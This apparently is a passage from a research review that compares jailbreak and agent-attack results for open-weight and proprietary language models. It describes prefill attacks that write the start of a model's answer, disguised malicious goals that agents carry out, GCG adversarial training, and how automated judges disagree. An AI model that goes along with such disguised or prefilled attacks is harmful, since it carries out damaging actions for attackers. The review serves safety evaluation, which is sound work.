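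The figure for gpt-oss probably makes it look safer than it is. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully achieves the malicious goal, and gpt-oss-120b is not a very capable agent. It completed 36.2% of the harmless tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 85.3%. It was also the only one of the eight agents that completed a larger share of the malicious tasks than of the harmless ones. A more capable model that was equally willing to comply would probably have done more damage. However, the figure may be biased in the other direction too, because the researchers tuned their attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, and attacks designed for one OpenAI model may work especially well on the models most closely related to it.

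The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different behaviour. The first ranks open models on how they answer dangerous requests in text. The second concerns agents that send emails, move money and change files, where a harmful step can look like ordinary office work. Nearly all the agents refused malicious goals when the researchers stated them plainly, and failed only when attacks disguised the same goals. A model can therefore be very good at recognising a dangerous question and still carry out a dangerous task. OpenAI's open and closed models share this weakness, which suggests that it comes from how the company trains or equips its models rather than from publishing the weights.

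### The same weights in a different setting

Keeping a model's weights fixed shows how much its results can change without any training. In DTap, with the same weights, GPT-5.2's rate under direct attack fell from 58.8% in OpenAI's agent software to 38.6% in OpenClaw, while its success on harmless tasks fell by only two points. The 20-point drop is larger than the difference between GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b in the same software.

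The way a user reaches a model can matter even more. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public collection, through two of DeepSeek's interfaces, one built for chat and the other for filling in missing text. Without any attack, 1.7% of the chat responses were unsafe, compared with 40.6% of those from the text-filling interface. Writing the start of the response for the model raised the rates to 59.6% and 93.5%.

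Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its response, but a company can withhold that option from users of its proprietary model. On AdvBench, attacking gpt-oss-120b this way never worked when the model reasoned before answering, but it worked 35.2% of the time when reasoning was kept to a minimum. Against GPT-5.2, it worked 0.2% of the time, the same rate as with no attack. But for GPT-5.2 the researchers could only insert their text as an earlier message in the conversation, which is probably a weaker attack. Some of a proprietary model's apparent robustness may therefore come from what its interface doesn't allow.

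### One pretrained model, several kinds of training

The comparisons closest to the ideal experiment start from the same model and change only the post-training. They show that post-training can raise or lower safety scores by tens of points.

The clearest examples involve distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Llama and Qwen models on reasoning written by R1. On AdvBench, attacks that add a line of reasoning to the prompt succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 7.9% of the time before this fine-tuning and 58.6% after. That 51-point increase is slightly larger than the gap between the proprietary and open-weight medians in the robot study. But the distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted the same kind of attack better than the original models.

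Deniz and colleagues compared R1 distillation with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which the developer of the Cogito models uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, R1 distillation lowered the score for refusing harmful requests from 96.6 to 73.4 and jailbreak resistance from 55.4 to 43.9. The score for what they call adversarial robustness fell the most, from 56.9 to 2.6. On Qwen2.5-14B, R1 distillation had a similar effect, while IDA improved adversarial robustness.

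Their explanation starts from how the student learns. R1 and the smaller models divide text into tokens differently, so the student can't compare its own next-token probabilities with R1's. It learns only to reproduce R1's answers, by minimising

−log p(y | x)

where y is R1's answer to the prompt x. This loss is lowest when the student gives R1's exact wording a probability of 1. Deniz and colleagues argue that the student becomes overconfident as a result, so that a small change to the input can flip its answer. A student trained on its own attempts would get feedback on its mistakes and keep smoother judgments. As supporting evidence, they compared the internal activations of each distilled model with those of the original on 50 altered prompts. The average similarity was only 0.09 for the R1 version of Llama but 0.83 for the IDA version, where 1 means that the activations point in the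 same direction.

There are reasons to doubt this account. The adversarial robustness tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. One task, for example, is to judge whether a slightly altered film review is positive or negative. Guessing would be right about half the time on most of these tasks, so fragile judgments alone can't explain a score of 2.6. More likely, many responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the test cut them off at 2,048 tokens while the model was still reasoning. The R1-distilled Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 on the same tests, so distillation from R1 doesn't always cause a collapse. The drop in refusals, which is much smaller, is better evidence about safety.

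Developers also train more than one model from the same base. Alibaba made two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version was among the three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, while the direct version did worse than Google's Gemma 3 12B. For Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, the direct version was safer. So reasoning doesn't reliably make a model safer, and something else in each company's training must matter.

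Medical fine-tuning made little difference on average. Nakao and Takemoto compared the 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and only seven of the 14 improved. All of the UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. UltraMedical, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM all started from Llama 3 or 3.1 models, so the opposite results probably come from choices their developers made during fine-tuning.

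### Llama 2-Chat against a cheaper method

If repeated RLHF on a large stock of human judgments makes models safer, open-weight models trained this way should be safer than other open-weight models. In early 2024, *HarmBench* tested 24 open and nine proprietary models with 18 kinds of attack. Among the open models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, which was trained this way, had the lowest average attack success rates. Robustness varied far more between model families than within them, and *HarmBench* concludes from this that training data and methods matter much more than size.

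The same paper describes a much cheaper way to get similar results. The researchers started from the pretrained version of Mistral 7B and trained it against GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text that makes a model comply. They kept a pool of 180 attacks and continually updated them to work on the current model. Training combined three losses. The first was

−log(1 − p(harmful opening | attack))

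This loss is 2.3 if the model would begin the harmful answer with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if that probability is 0.1. The second loss rewarded a standard refusal, and the third came from ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful.

The new model was trained for 16 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and GCG then worked on it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The method used no human preference judgments. However, it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those where another model rewrites the request, and Llama 2-Chat resisted more of the attacks overall. The new model also scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of Mistral 7B. These results modestly support the idea that a large and varied pipeline gives broader protection, but Meta's pipeline differed from this one in so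 many ways that we can't tell from this comparison which part was responsible.

Small differences between models in such tests also depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated judges with human labels. By the human labels, GCG succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3, which is no real difference. HarmBench's own classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed cases where Llama-3 complied with requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged many refusals as harmful. Two research teams using different judges could therefore run the same attack on the same models and disagree about which is safer. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 5.9% and 31.8%.

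Meta's later models did not keep the lead. The Llama models in the robot study, all from the Llama 3 generations and including medical versions, had violation rates above 60%. Meta is unlikely to have had fewer preference judgments or less experience with RLHF by then. Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests well in ordinary text, scoring 96.6 in *aiXamine*, so the unfamiliar robot format is part of the explanation. Meta's policy of leaving some safety decisions to developers who use its models may be another part.

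### Closed models that comply

The proprietary model that did worst in the robot study was a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a violation rate of 93.3%. By then, OpenAI had been running ChatGPT for more than a year and had pioneered the use of RLHF in chatbots. It had the method, the data and the users, but the model was still unsafe in this setting. The deployment hypothesis could still hold if OpenAI needed longer to turn what it learned into better training. Its later models did improve, but open-weight models also improved over the same period.

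GPT-4o is a more recent example, resisting only 5% of the attacks in *aiXamine* in which another model kept rewriting the request. A small Grok 3 model resisted none, while the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B resisted 97%. The Qwen result may be inflated, because the jailbreak tests use requests from AdvBench, which any developer can train on. On a test of harmful text that uses OpenAI's moderation tool, the same Qwen model scored 41, compared with 99 for GPT-4o. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, seems to have concentrated on some kinds of harm and neglected others.

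Proprietary models also differ in how they respond when an attacker writes a harmful opening to their answer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, adding such an opening raised the rate of unsafe responses on AdvBench from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests found a similar difference between Google's and Anthropic's models. Whether a developer has trained a model to resist a particular attack, or blocked the interface that allows it, seems to matter more than whether the model is proprietary.

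### What the evidence gives for each cause

The table lists the candidate causes and the best available evidence for each. A share estimates how many points of the gap a cause accounts for. A direction shows only whether the cause makes models safer or less safe. The rows overlap because a company's priorities influence how much safety data it buys, and newer models usually have better training. Even good estimates for every row would therefore not add up to 100%.

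| Candidate cause | Best evidence | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds of RLHF | Four rounds beat one in Wolf and colleagues' small-model experiment, even with the same amount of data for each reward model, but they measured general quality | A direction for quality, nothing for the safety gap |
| Human preference data | Llama 2 became more cautious as Meta added safety data, while later methods taught refusal with very little | A direction, with returns that shrink quickly for plain requests |
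| Deployment feedback | OpenAI measured 65% to 80% fewer undesired answers in sensitive ChatGPT conversations after retraining and product changes | A direction for one product, nothing for the gap |
| External safeguards | Red-teamers found it far harder to get dangerous answers through Anthropic's newest classifiers, but CAISI ran its refusal tests only with filters on | A direction, probably a strong one for weapons |
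| Size and recency | In Nakao and Takemoto's regression, one standard deviation of each covers 23.5 of the 45.5 points between the average open model and the proprietary median | A share of about half, if proprietary models really are that much larger and newer, and part of it is better training |
| Distillation | Attack success on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6% in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, but two Qwen models improved | A direction that depends on the model, and no share of the overall gap |
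| Developer priorities | Open and closed models from the same company and generation scored within about three points of each other on jailbreaks in Deniz and colleagues' tests, while OpenAI and Google were about 19 points apart | A direction, though only by inference, because nobody measured priorities themselves |
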